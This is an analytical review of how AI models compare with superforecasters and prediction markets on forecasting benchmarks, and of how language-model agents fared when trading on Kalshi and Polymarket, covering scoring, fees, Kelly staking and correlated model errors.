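ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Each round has 500 questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and a program generates the other half from data such as stock prices and economic statistics.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. In a test of whether superforecasters were more accurate, the p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results are consistent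 with equal accuracy but don't prove it. On market questions, Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' combined forecast (the median for each question), which no AI system had done before.

ForecastBench's human results are old and cover few market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, counts 39 superforecasters who each made one set of forecasts, in July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their data questions had resolved. The newest AI systems answered different questions, so the benchmark's organisers adjust the scores for question difficulty.

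Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticises comparing AI systems that keep improving with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasts, but the Forecasting Research Institute also warns that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026.

Language models quickly narrowed the gap with superforecasters. In October 2025, the best model's Brier score was 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. Models had already overtaken the general public, whose median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd within a year.

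### Metaculus and Prophet Arena

Metaculus avoids relying on an old baseline by giving bots and its team of expert "Pros" the same questions in the same season. From January to April 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and ten Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus chose the ten bots for its bot team by their results on the questions the Pros did not answer, so it was less likely to pick bots that had been lucky on the shared ones.

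For a yes-or-no question, the score between the teams is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the probability the bots gave the actual outcome to the probability the Pros gave it. The bot team averaged −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), meaning it gave the actual outcome about 1% less probability than the Pros did. In the second quarter of 2025, it had averaged −20.03, or about 18% less.

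The summer average was closer to zero than the spring one, but it is a less precise estimate. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports an average difference of −0.26 and a p-value of 0.935. These figures imply a standard error of about 3.2, so the true difference could be around six points in either direction. Even with the variation seen in spring, it would take about 840 questions for a true gap of 1.25 to reach twice its standard error.

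The best individual forecasters were still human. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring. Adding more bots to the team didn't help, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08 against the Pros.

In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots, AI systems held five of the top ten places in August 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes these systems as close to top human performance, though de Neufville works with an AI forecasting company. The rankings also reward answering many questions, which is easier for a bot. In the spring Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 participants, but also 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions.

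Smaller models can also compete after training on past questions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, Foresight-32B reached first place on Prophet Arena's live sports leaderboard. On separate Metaculus questions, it had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.211 for the much larger Qwen3-235B.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. The spring tournament results are consistent with a gap, since none of the bots that Metaculus built from a general model, a news search and a standard prompt reached the top ten, and only one reached the top 20.

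### Calibrated but uninformative

A Brier score combines two abilities: calibration and discrimination, which is how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them by grouping together forecasts with the same stated probability:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination.

Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the events given that probability happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that frequency and the base rate.

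Suppose 30 out of 100 events happen, so uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Here are three forecasters:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Events that happen | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 30% for all 100 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| Informative | 10% for 60, 60% for 40 | 6 and 24 | 0 | 0.060 | 0.150 |
| Overconfident | 5% for 60, 90% for 40 | 6 and 24 | 0.038 | 0.060 | 0.188 |

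The uninformative forecaster is perfectly calibrated but gives every event the same probability. The overconfident forecaster separates the events as well as the informative one does, and could match that forecaster by changing 5% to 10% and 90% to 60%. Developers make this kind of correction with Platt scaling, which fits a formula to past forecasts and outcomes and uses it to adjust new ones. Platt scaling can't help the uninformative forecaster, because it would adjust all of its identical forecasts by the same amount. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a Metaculus analysis in which Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016.

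KalshiBench, a 2025 study, tested frontier models on 300 questions from the exchange Kalshi. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) reports that the models were systematically overconfident and that most scored worse than they would have by giving the base rate as their probability for every question. This happens only when a forecaster's calibration error is greater than its discrimination.

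Li and colleagues found somewhat better results when they gave six models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions without news or prices. On questions that resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better, compared with 0.216 for the base rate. Their discrimination therefore exceeded their calibration error by only 0.024 to 0.033. Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.210, too close to the base rate to show a difference, and the 7B version did worse than the base rate, at 0.234. Newer Claude models did not do better than older ones, and Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.1.

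The base rate has an unfair advantage in this comparison because Li and colleagues calculated it from the outcomes of the same questions. They call the questions "post-cutoff", meaning that they resolved after the models' training data ended, but three of the four Claude models have listed cutoffs after 30 June 2025 and may have seen some of the answers in training. Opus 4.1, the exception, had the best score, so seeing answers probably didn't help the others much.

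### Forecasts over a question's life

Forecasters and markets should both become more accurate as news arrives. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models' forecasts on 150 Kalshi markets at five points between each market's opening and closing. The models could search web pages from before the forecast date but couldn't see the market price.

The table shows the Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the market's. A positive score means the model's forecasts were more accurate than the market's.

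| Model | Just after opening | 25% | 50% | 75% | Just before closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.17 | 0.06 | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.83 |
| Kimi-k2.5 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.58 | −0.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.09 | −0.10 | −0.34 | −0.60 | −0.96 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.08 | −0.25 | −0.37 | −0.51 | −0.73 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.13 | −0.40 | −0.96 | −1.02 | −1.33 |

These scores don't mean the models became less accurate. If the market's Brier score fell from 0.20 to 0.04, for example, Claude's would have fallen from about 0.17 to 0.07, a smaller improvement than the market's.

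Models did best when market prices were closest to 50%. Claude's skill score was 0.30 when the price was within ten points of 50%, but −0.69 when the price was below 10% or above 90%. When Claude's forecast differed from the price by more than 20 points, the forecast was closer to the outcome in 81% of cases with prices near 50%, but in only 20% of cases with prices near 0% or 100%.

Lee and colleagues don't report confidence intervals, and each market appears up to five times in these figures, so the early advantage is tentative. Many of the markets were also small, with a median trading volume of $35,000, so their opening prices may have been easy to beat. Leaked search results could have helped the models too, but they would also have helped just before closing, when every model was far behind the market.

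Search helped most just before closing, when it raised every model's skill score by at least 0.73. Just after opening, its effect ranged from −0.08 to 0.21. Search sometimes lowered the score, most clearly for GPT-5.2 on politics, from about zero to −0.48.

*TimeSeek* shows how accurate the forecasts were at each stage, but not whether individual news stories moved them by the right amount. Researchers could check this by following a model's forecasts on many questions until the questions resolve, then comparing movement and uncertainty as described earlier. For a question that starts at 0.30, the squared changes in a Bayesian's forecast, including the final jump to 0 or 1, add up to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average. A model whose total is higher on average is overreacting to news or changing its forecasts at random.

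Practical experience suggests that agents do sometimes overreact. Bot builders told Metaculus that their bots sometimes mistook an open question for a settled one and gave a nearly certain forecast. Among prize winners in autumn 2025, bots that limited how extreme their forecasts could be tended to score higher. Telling a model to update like a Bayesian doesn't seem to fix this. In two small sets of experiments, prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles did significantly worse than others.

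### Showing a model the market price

ForecastBench's prompts for market questions include a market price from ten days before the forecast is due. ForecastBench also runs its own models on the same questions without the price, which shows how much the models rely on it.

ForecastBench reports scores from 0 to 100. According to Epoch AI, 50 corresponds to an uninformed guess and 100 is perfect. The table shows Dominus's figures from August 2026, converted to approximate Brier scores.

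| Forecaster | ForecastBench score | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| Market price on the due date | 72.3 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

The models in ForecastBench were much more accurate when they saw the market price, but they would have done better by copying it. Their changes to the price reduced accuracy as much as moving every price up or down at random by about 13 percentage points. The models had no search tools, so they had little reason to disagree with traders who could read the news.

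Many of the other entries stay close to the price. Among the top 30, up to 67% of an entry's forecasts were within half a point of a market price. Good Judgment points to a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it saw. The correlation is consistent with copying, but half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five points of 0 or 100%, where any sensible forecaster would mostly agree with the market. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

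Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. No entry did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests. The test used the market price on the due date, which is ten days newer and more accurate than the price in the prompt, although Dominus describes it as the price the entries were shown. In a fairer comparison with the price in the prompt, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying that price.

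Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the due-date price by 0.022 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.040) and 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035) in Brier score, respectively. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark's human standard, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which drew attention because it had already scored well on many of the same questions. The system probably adds something to the price, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

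Comparing ForecastBench scores across dates can also be misleading. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed and their advantage over the market stayed the same. The scale had shifted because the average market question had become harder.

### How much room there is above a good price

Suppose a market price is b, the model's forecast is p, and the best probability anyone could give with the available evidence is q. The model's expected advantage over the market in Brier score is

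(b − q)² − (p − q)².

Even a perfect forecaster can improve on the market's expected Brier score by only the square of the market's error. If the price is off by five points, the largest possible gain is 0.0025. If the price is 0.60 and the right probability is 0.65, a forecast of 0.75 is expected to score worse than the market price, even though the price was too low.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, explain the same limit through Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score. The price in a busy market is usually close to calibrated, so a model can gain little from better calibration. To beat the price, it has to discriminate better than all the traders together, by more than its own calibration error. They expect a good model's advantage to be about 0.01–0.03. This may be optimistic for liquid markets, because even a perfect model would average a 0.02 advantage only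 if prices were off by about 14 points.

Cassi's advantage of 0.022 falls within that range. However, some of ForecastBench's questions come from Manifold, where people bet play money, and from Metaculus, where they don't trade. An advantage over those forecasters may not hold on a liquid exchange, where it would also have to exceed trading costs.

Small advantages are also hard to detect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate how many questions a study needs for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, assuming that the model differs from the price by 15 points on each question. Detecting an advantage of 0.02 takes about 350 questions, and detecting one of 0.01 takes about 1,400. By the same formula, detecting a perfect forecaster's advantage over a market that is always off by five points would take about 2,500 questions. The paper's model results are simulated, so they don't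 show which models have such advantages.

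## Turning a probability into a profitable trade

A forecaster who is more accurate than the market can still lose money. Fees and spreads can cost more than the forecast is worth, a bet can be too large for the trader's wealth, and orders can go through mainly when whoever is on the other side knows more.

Language models have mostly lost money on real prediction markets. In early 2026, six models traded on Kalshi with real money for eight weeks, and each lost between 16% and 31%. Bad forecasts may explain some of these losses, but so may the rules for trading on them. When researchers applied five trading rules to the same forecasts, the results ranged from a loss of 55.5% to a profit of 15.9%.

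### What a trade costs

An exchange has one price for buyers and a lower one for sellers, and the difference is the spread. Someone who wants to trade immediately also pays a fee. Arora and Malpani (2026), in *PredictionMarketBench*, give Kalshi's fee per contract as

0.07 × price × (1 − price).

Traders who post an offer and wait for someone to accept it pay a quarter of this.

Suppose a contract has a true probability of 0.62, and the exchange's prices are 0.61 for buyers and 0.59 for sellers. A buyer who correctly forecasts 0.62 pays 0.61 plus a fee of about 0.017, or about 0.627 in total. The trade has an expected loss of about 0.007, even though the buyer's forecast was two points better than the midpoint price of 0.60.

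Arora and Malpani replayed the recorded orders from four Kalshi events in January 2026, covering Bitcoin, New York's temperature and American football. They compared a small language model with a program that traded at random and with a simple rule that bet on prices returning to their recent average. Each started with $1,000 per event.

| Trader | Contracts traded | Return | Result per contract |
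|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 2,077 | −2.77% | −5.3 cents |
| Random program | 83 | −0.13% | −6.2 cents |
| Simple rule | 714 | +1.67% | +9.3 cents |

The language model lost over 20 times as much as the random program, mainly because it traded 25 times as many contracts. A trader with no advantage loses more by trading more, and the model traded this much even though its prompt covered the fees and included an instruction to trade only when it found a clear advantage. Four events are too few to judge any trader's skill, and the rule made nearly all its profit on Bitcoin.

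Large orders also cost more per contract, because the buyer uses up the cheapest offers and must then take more expensive ones. *PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) simulated purchases against real Polymarket offers, and the returns of the two profitable models fell as the order size rose from $10 to $1,000.

### When the other side knows more

Posting an offer saves on fees, but better-informed traders may accept it when it is a bad deal for the trader who posted it. Suppose the right probability is 0.62, and upcoming news is equally likely to raise it to 0.74 or lower it to 0.50. A trader offers to buy at 0.60. People who have already seen the news will sell at that price only if the news is bad. If a third of the sellers have seen it, the contracts the trader buys are worth only 0.58 on average. The trader avoids an average loss only if no more than a sixth of the sellers are informed.

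This is a form of the winner's curse, since getting the contract suggests it was a bad trade. It matters on real exchanges because most participants end up competing against professional traders, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026).

Language model agents may be especially exposed because they are slow. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested agents that trade stocks and found that they chose the right kind of news but acted too late to profit from it.

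### How much to stake

In 1956 John Kelly published a rule for the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over many bets. For a contract with price q that pays 1 with probability p, the rule is to stake this share of wealth:

(p − q) / (1 − q).

At a price of 0.60 and a belief of 0.70, the stake is 0.10 / 0.40, or 25% of wealth. Winning raises wealth by 16.7%, and losing reduces it by 25%.

Suppose the true probability is only 0.62. The bet is still profitable on average, because each dollar staked earns an expected 3.3 cents. But wins and losses multiply over repeated bets, so the growth of wealth depends on the average change in its logarithm:

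0.62 × log(1.167) + 0.38 × log(0.75) = −0.014.

Wealth therefore shrinks by about 1.4% per bet in logarithmic terms. After 100 bets, a typical trader would have about a quarter of the original money. The average over many traders would be 2.3 times the original amount, but only because a few would have been extremely lucky.

Staking a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount protects against errors in the forecast:

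| Stake | Growth per bet if the true probability is 0.70 | Growth per bet if it is 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (full Kelly) | +2.2% | −1.4% |
| 12.5% (half Kelly) | +1.6% | −0.1% |
| 6.25% (quarter Kelly) | +0.9% | +0.1% |

Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) show in *KellyBench* that, without fees, a trader who follows the full Kelly rule gains in the long run only if his probabilities have a better expected logarithmic score than the market's. In the example, 0.70 is further from the true probability than 0.60, so the trader loses despite choosing the right side. He can profit from the same forecast with a smaller stake.

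Grady and colleagues tested models on a simulated season of English Premier League football. The models received past match data, wrote their own forecasting programs, and bet at real bookmakers' odds, which included a margin of about 5.3%. Every model lost money on average over five runs, and some runs ended in ruin. The best model, GPT-5.4, lost 8%, and only three of the 25 runs made a profit.

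The models had to bet on every match day but could bet as little as a penny, so they could have kept almost all of their money. Grady and colleagues found that the models made little allowance for errors in their own estimates and rarely adapted after losses. The matches were from the 2023–24 season, so the models may have seen the results in training, but if they did, it didn't help them enough to make a profit.

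### Six models with real money

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices and a summary of its positions and recent results. It could search the web, write notes and place orders. The program stopped models from putting more than 15% of their account into one market.

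From 9 February, the same models could also trade on Polymarket with real money. They had to choose from 29 selected series of markets on Kalshi, but could search the whole exchange on Polymarket. "Winners" in the table are positions that were held until the event was decided and made a profit.

| Model | Kalshi trades | Kalshi winners | Kalshi return | Polymarket trades | Polymarket winners | Polymarket return |
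|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | 30.9% | −16.0% | 95 | 10.5% | −0.09% |
| Grok 4.20 | 424 | 51.9% | −20.0% | 18 | 71.4% | −1.85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | 48.0% | −20.5% | 127 | 43.5% | −0.42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | 41.0% | −25.9% | 86 | 33.3% | −2.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | 28.8% | −30.5% | 155 | 14.3% | −1.81% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | 15.4% | −30.8% | 0 | | 0.00% |

Zhang and colleagues report average returns of −22.6% on Kalshi and −1.1% on Polymarket over the same month. The Kalshi figure doesn't match their account values. The average account was already down 13.8% by 14 February and finished down 24%, so it lost only about 12% of its remaining money in the last 23 days. The models still did much worse on Kalshi, but the gap was probably smaller than reported.

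The small losses on Polymarket don't show that the models traded well there, because a model that keeps most of its money in cash can't lose much. One model never traded, and GLM-4.7 lost almost nothing even though it made a profit on only about a tenth of its settled positions. Zhang and colleagues say they can't tell whether the models chose better markets on Polymarket or found more favourable prices there. Smaller bets could also explain much of the difference.

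Zhang and colleagues attribute a model's success mainly to the accuracy of its first trade in each market, and then to its ability to add to positions that turned out to be right. They report that the amount of research made no difference. The evidence for accuracy is weaker than their ranking of these factors suggests. On Kalshi, the rank correlation between a model's share of winners and its return is 0.66, which could easily be chance with six models. Among the five models that traded on Polymarket, the correlation is −0.5.

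The share of winning trades is also a poor measure of accuracy unless one knows the prices paid. A trader who buys at 0.20 breaks even before fees by winning 20% of the time, while one who buys at 0.80 has to win 80% of the time. Grok 4.20 could therefore win 71.4% of its settled positions on Polymarket and still lose money. With only 18 trades, 71.4% must be either 5 wins out of 7 or 10 out of 14, so the win rate could also have been luck.

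Weather contracts made up 71–97% of each model's settled positions on Kalshi, so the results mostly show how well the models traded on the weather. Most of these contracts last only briefly, and in Lee and colleagues' forecasting tests, three of the six models had done worst against Kalshi prices just before markets closed. The choice of markets may therefore have put those three at a disadvantage.

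Trading costs probably contributed to the losses. The models closed 51–83% of their positions early, and most models lost money on these trades on average. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a contract that costs 50 cents to buy and can be sold immediately for 48. With the Kalshi fees described above, buying and selling this contract would lose about 5.5 cents, or 11% of the purchase price. Doing this twice with the whole account would lose about a fifth of it. The study doesn't separate these costs from losses due to bad forecasts.

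Delays may have made the trades worse. The models based their decisions on prices from the start of each cycle, and their orders often failed because nobody would trade at the price they wanted. A buy order at an old price tends to fail after good news and go through after bad news, so the trader ends up with the worse contracts.

Related bets add a further risk because they can all lose at once. Grok 4.20's Kalshi account was up 15.5% by 6 February, but five days later it fell 9% in about five hours when several related bets went wrong. Limiting the amount bet in each market does little to prevent this, because ten bets on similar weather can behave like one large bet.

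Many people lose money on these exchanges too. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* cites an analysis in which more than half of accounts lost money on those elections. Losing money therefore doesn't show that the models trade worse than typical users.

Zhang and colleagues also tested four newer models for three days in March, but with simulated money and orders that always went through. On Kalshi, their returns ranged from −4.09% for GLM-5 to +1.22% for GPT-5.4, which made only five trades. On Polymarket, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.02% and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.06%. These results aren't comparable with those from the real-money accounts, and three days is too short to judge the models' skill.

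### More accurate but less profitable

Training a model to be right more often can make it a worse trader. Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025), in *The Losing Winner*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to predict whether the next day's Bitcoin market would rise, fall or stay about the same. The training reward was 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Accuracy improved, but returns in simulated trading fell. According to a later paper that cites the study, the most accurate version lost 14.8%.

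Jang and colleagues blame the reward, which didn't depend on the size of price changes. A trader who gains 1% on six days and loses 3% on four is right 60% of the time but ends up about 6% down.

Training on outcomes can work better when the model learns to give probabilities. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction market questions and news headlines. The model became better calibrated, and they estimated a return of more than 10% in simulated Polymarket trading. A trader needs a probability to compare with the price, and a label like "rise" doesn't provide one.

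Cheng and colleagues also found a mismatch between accuracy and profit. In February 2026 they gave seven models about 5,100 Polymarket contracts each, along with news, prices and outstanding offers. A model could either skip a contract or buy up to $10 worth, with the amount proportional to its stated confidence. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Correct predictions | Average stated confidence | Return |
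|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0 | 85.5 | +6.2 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 62.1 | 85.9 | +17.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 59.1 | 86.2 | −12.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.0 | 83.6 | −17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 53.5 | 83.8 | −11.4 |
| Trinity Large | 42.7 | 87.1 | −9.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.6 | 80.8 | −25.2 |

Every model was overconfident, and average confidence was nearly the same across models even though accuracy varied. The three models that Cheng and colleagues examined by topic averaged above 80% confidence on every topic, including cryptocurrency prices, where they lost heavily.

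The rules may have caused some of this overconfidence. The program discarded any trade with confidence below 60%, but buying a contract at 0.10 is a good bet if it has a 0.30 probability of paying out. A model could make this bet only by overstating its confidence.

The profits may also have been luck. MiMo-V2-Flash made a few enormous gains on unlikely events. Its average return per trade was 0.02 standard deviations, which would be only about 1.4 standard errors above zero if the 5,100 trades were independent. Gemini 3 Flash's average would be about 0.7 standard errors above zero. Many contracts concerned the same events, so the trades were not independent and the real uncertainty is greater. By the same calculation, the losses of Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax M2.5 are far too large to be chance.

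### The same forecasts with five trading rules

In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the trading rule matters by replaying decisions from Raven, their agent that trades on Polymarket. They kept the markets, prices and forecasts the same and changed only which trades the agent made and how much it staked.

| Rule | Trades | Return | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
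| $10 on every contract that the forecast makes look cheap | 58 | −10.7% | −24.7% to +3.2% |
| Same trades, with stakes proportional to the gap between forecast and price | 58 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
| $10 wherever the gap is more than five points | 48 | −9.3% | −25.1% to +6.8% |
| $10 on trades that pass Raven's risk checks | 42 | −4.7% | −20.6% to +11.5% |
| Raven's risk checks with quarter-Kelly stakes | 42 | +15.9% | +3.8% to +30.0% |

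The forecasts were poor, with a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. Betting more when the gap between forecast and market price was larger turned a modest loss into a severe one, so many of the largest gaps must have been forecasting mistakes. Traders in general face this danger, because searching for the largest gaps also finds the largest forecasting errors.

Raven's checks reject trades with outdated prices, low confidence, few available offers or too much money already on the same event. The 16 trades they rejected had lost 26% at equal stakes. But the remaining trades became profitable only with the final rule.

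That profit is promising but tentative. The return stays above 12% whichever single trade is left out. However, Wang and colleagues tested their rule on their own agent's records and valued some undecided contracts at market prices. The confidence intervals were also calculated as if the trades were independent, although many were bets against dramatic events at around the same time. A larger replay of 132 trades returned 5.9%, with an interval of −4.5% to +16.1%, but it used flat $10 stakes and so didn't test the quarter-Kelly rule.

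One of Raven's recorded recommendations shows how an error in updating can lead to an oversized bet. In March 2026 the market price implied a 65.4% chance that crude oil would reach an official price of $100 by the end of the month. Raven started from this probability and subtracted 20 points because of the settlement rules, 17 because the event page mentioned oil only "above 70", 10 because little time was left, and 0.4 because of readers' comments. Its final estimate was 18%, and at that probability the full Kelly rule would stake 72.5% of wealth on No.

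Other traders could read the same rules and look up the oil price, so the market price probably already reflected them. But Raven divided the odds by 8.6, as though it had strong private evidence. Using a quarter of the Kelly stake reduced the bet to 18.1% of wealth but didn't correct the forecast.

### Does a larger stake mean more confidence?

In laboratory asset markets, models mostly traded in the direction of their forecasts. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) tested whether the size of a model's bets also carries information. Three models predicted whether six other models would answer 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. The predicting models started with a million units of fictional money and bet between 1 and 100,000 units on each prediction at even odds.

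| Stake | Bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Larger bets were more often right, but this may overstate how well the models judged each question. Between the first and last rounds, average accuracy rose from 75% to 87%, and the models' average balance grew from 1 million to 6.7 million. The models could afford larger bets when their predictions were more accurate, so part of the link between bet size and accuracy may come from timing. Comparing bets within each round would remove this problem.

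The models were better at ranking their predictions than at choosing how much to stake. At even odds, a bet with a 74% chance of winning earns an average of 0.48 units per unit staked, so a model with money to spare gave up a lot of profit when it bet under 1,000. In one run, Qwen 3 Max bet a single unit on every prediction in the first round. Predictions were correct 81.5% of the time with betting and 79.1% without, a difference that could be chance.

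Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern on Polymarket, where all seven models had better returns when their stakes depended on their confidence. But the size of a stake should depend on how far the trader's belief is from the market price. A trader who is 99% sure of an event should bet heavily at a price of 0.50, but has no reason to buy at 0.99.

### How much a short record can prove

Profits are a noisy measure of skill. If a trader buys contracts at 0.60 when the true probability is 0.62, with equal stakes and no fees, it takes about 2,400 independent bets for the average profit to reach twice its standard error. If the true probability is 0.65, it takes about 360. The busiest model in *Prediction Arena*'s Polymarket accounts made 155 trades, and many of those were probably related.

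The same model can easily have both good and bad months. Grok 4.20 gained 10.9% over 112 trades in a 23-day run with real money, then lost 20% in the main Kalshi test. Someone who saw only the first run might have concluded that it could beat the market.

Stock trading gives longer records, but the results aren't encouraging. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) found that the advantages reported in short, selective studies disappeared when the tests covered longer periods and more stocks. The models took too little risk in rising markets and too much in falling ones. Yupeng Zhang (2026) found that models also timed their trades poorly within the day. A stock's returns were worse while the models held it than while they didn't, even after Zhang adjusted for how often they held it.

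*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, from November 2026, includes more recent models. None of its runs had a statistically significant alpha, which is the return beyond what market exposure alone would produce. A simple trend-following rule made more money than any of the agents. Even a year of trading in a single run was too short to tell most of the models apart.

That test replayed past markets. No live prediction market results seem to have been published yet for models released in the second half of 2026, so the real-money losses above are weak evidence of how those models would do. An informative new test would need to cover many unrelated events and record the model's probability, the price it paid and its costs for every trade. Researchers could then check whether a loss came from the forecast, the size of the bet or the cost of trading.

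## Correlated errors among language model traders

A trading account shows how well one model trades, but a market price depends on all the traders. The price can be more accurate than nearly all of them if they make different mistakes, because one trader's overpaying offsets another's underpaying, but adding traders doesn't correct a mistake they share.

Language models often make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them and none has seen the others' answers. In an experimental prediction market, ten copies of one model were no more accurate than a single copy. More capable models also tend to be more alike. This similarity makes the market price more accurate when the models' shared belief is right, but can keep the price far from the true value when that belief is wrong.

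### What a price gains from disagreement

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) uses an identity that shows exactly how much averaging forecasts helps. The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their average squared distance from the average forecast. Suppose two traders give an event probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.25 and 0.01, which average 0.13. The average forecast of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09. The reduction of 0.04 comes entirely from the traders' disagreement, so averaging would have gained nothing if both had said 0.7.

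To see what happens with many traders, suppose each of N traders has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two traders have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

(Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²) / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The term (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks as more traders join, but ρσ² stays the same however many there are. Ross and colleagues call it a floor. Since independent traders would have an average error with variance σ²/N, the N correlated traders are only as good as this number of independent ones:

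N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With ten traders and a correlation of 0.70, this is 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number, 10 traders | Effective number, 1,000 traders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The formula assumes the price is a simple average of equally good forecasts, while a real market gives more weight to traders with more money. It also accounts only for correlations between pairs of traders. Suppose three traders are each wrong on half of all questions, and any two are wrong together as often as independent traders would be. The formula gives three effective traders, but the majority's error rate could still vary. It is 75% if exactly two traders are wrong on three quarters of the questions and none is wrong on the rest, and 25% if all three are wrong on one quarter and only one is wrong on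 the rest.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems and found 5.2% that no model solved. The correlations between pairs of models implied that only 2.3% would go unsolved.

Traders with the same evidence can also push a price too far. Suppose ten copies of a model read the same article, and each one in turn takes the current price as its prior and triples the odds. In an LMSR market, the price goes from 0.50 to 0.75, then to 0.90, and ends above 0.9999. The right price is 0.75, because there was only one article. To avoid this, each later trader has to realise that the price already includes the article.

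### Agreement without contact

Traders who imitate one another will agree, but so will traders who learned from the same text or read the same news. Researchers can detect these common causes by asking each model separately, with prices and earlier trades hidden, because this prevents imitation but doesn't remove the influence of shared text or news.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used answers that two public leaderboards had already collected to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on the other, it was 42%, compared with 13%. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the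 time.

Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because a good multiple-choice question has a tempting wrong answer, and people would also agree more often than chance. But a mistake that traders share affects the market price in the same way whatever its cause.

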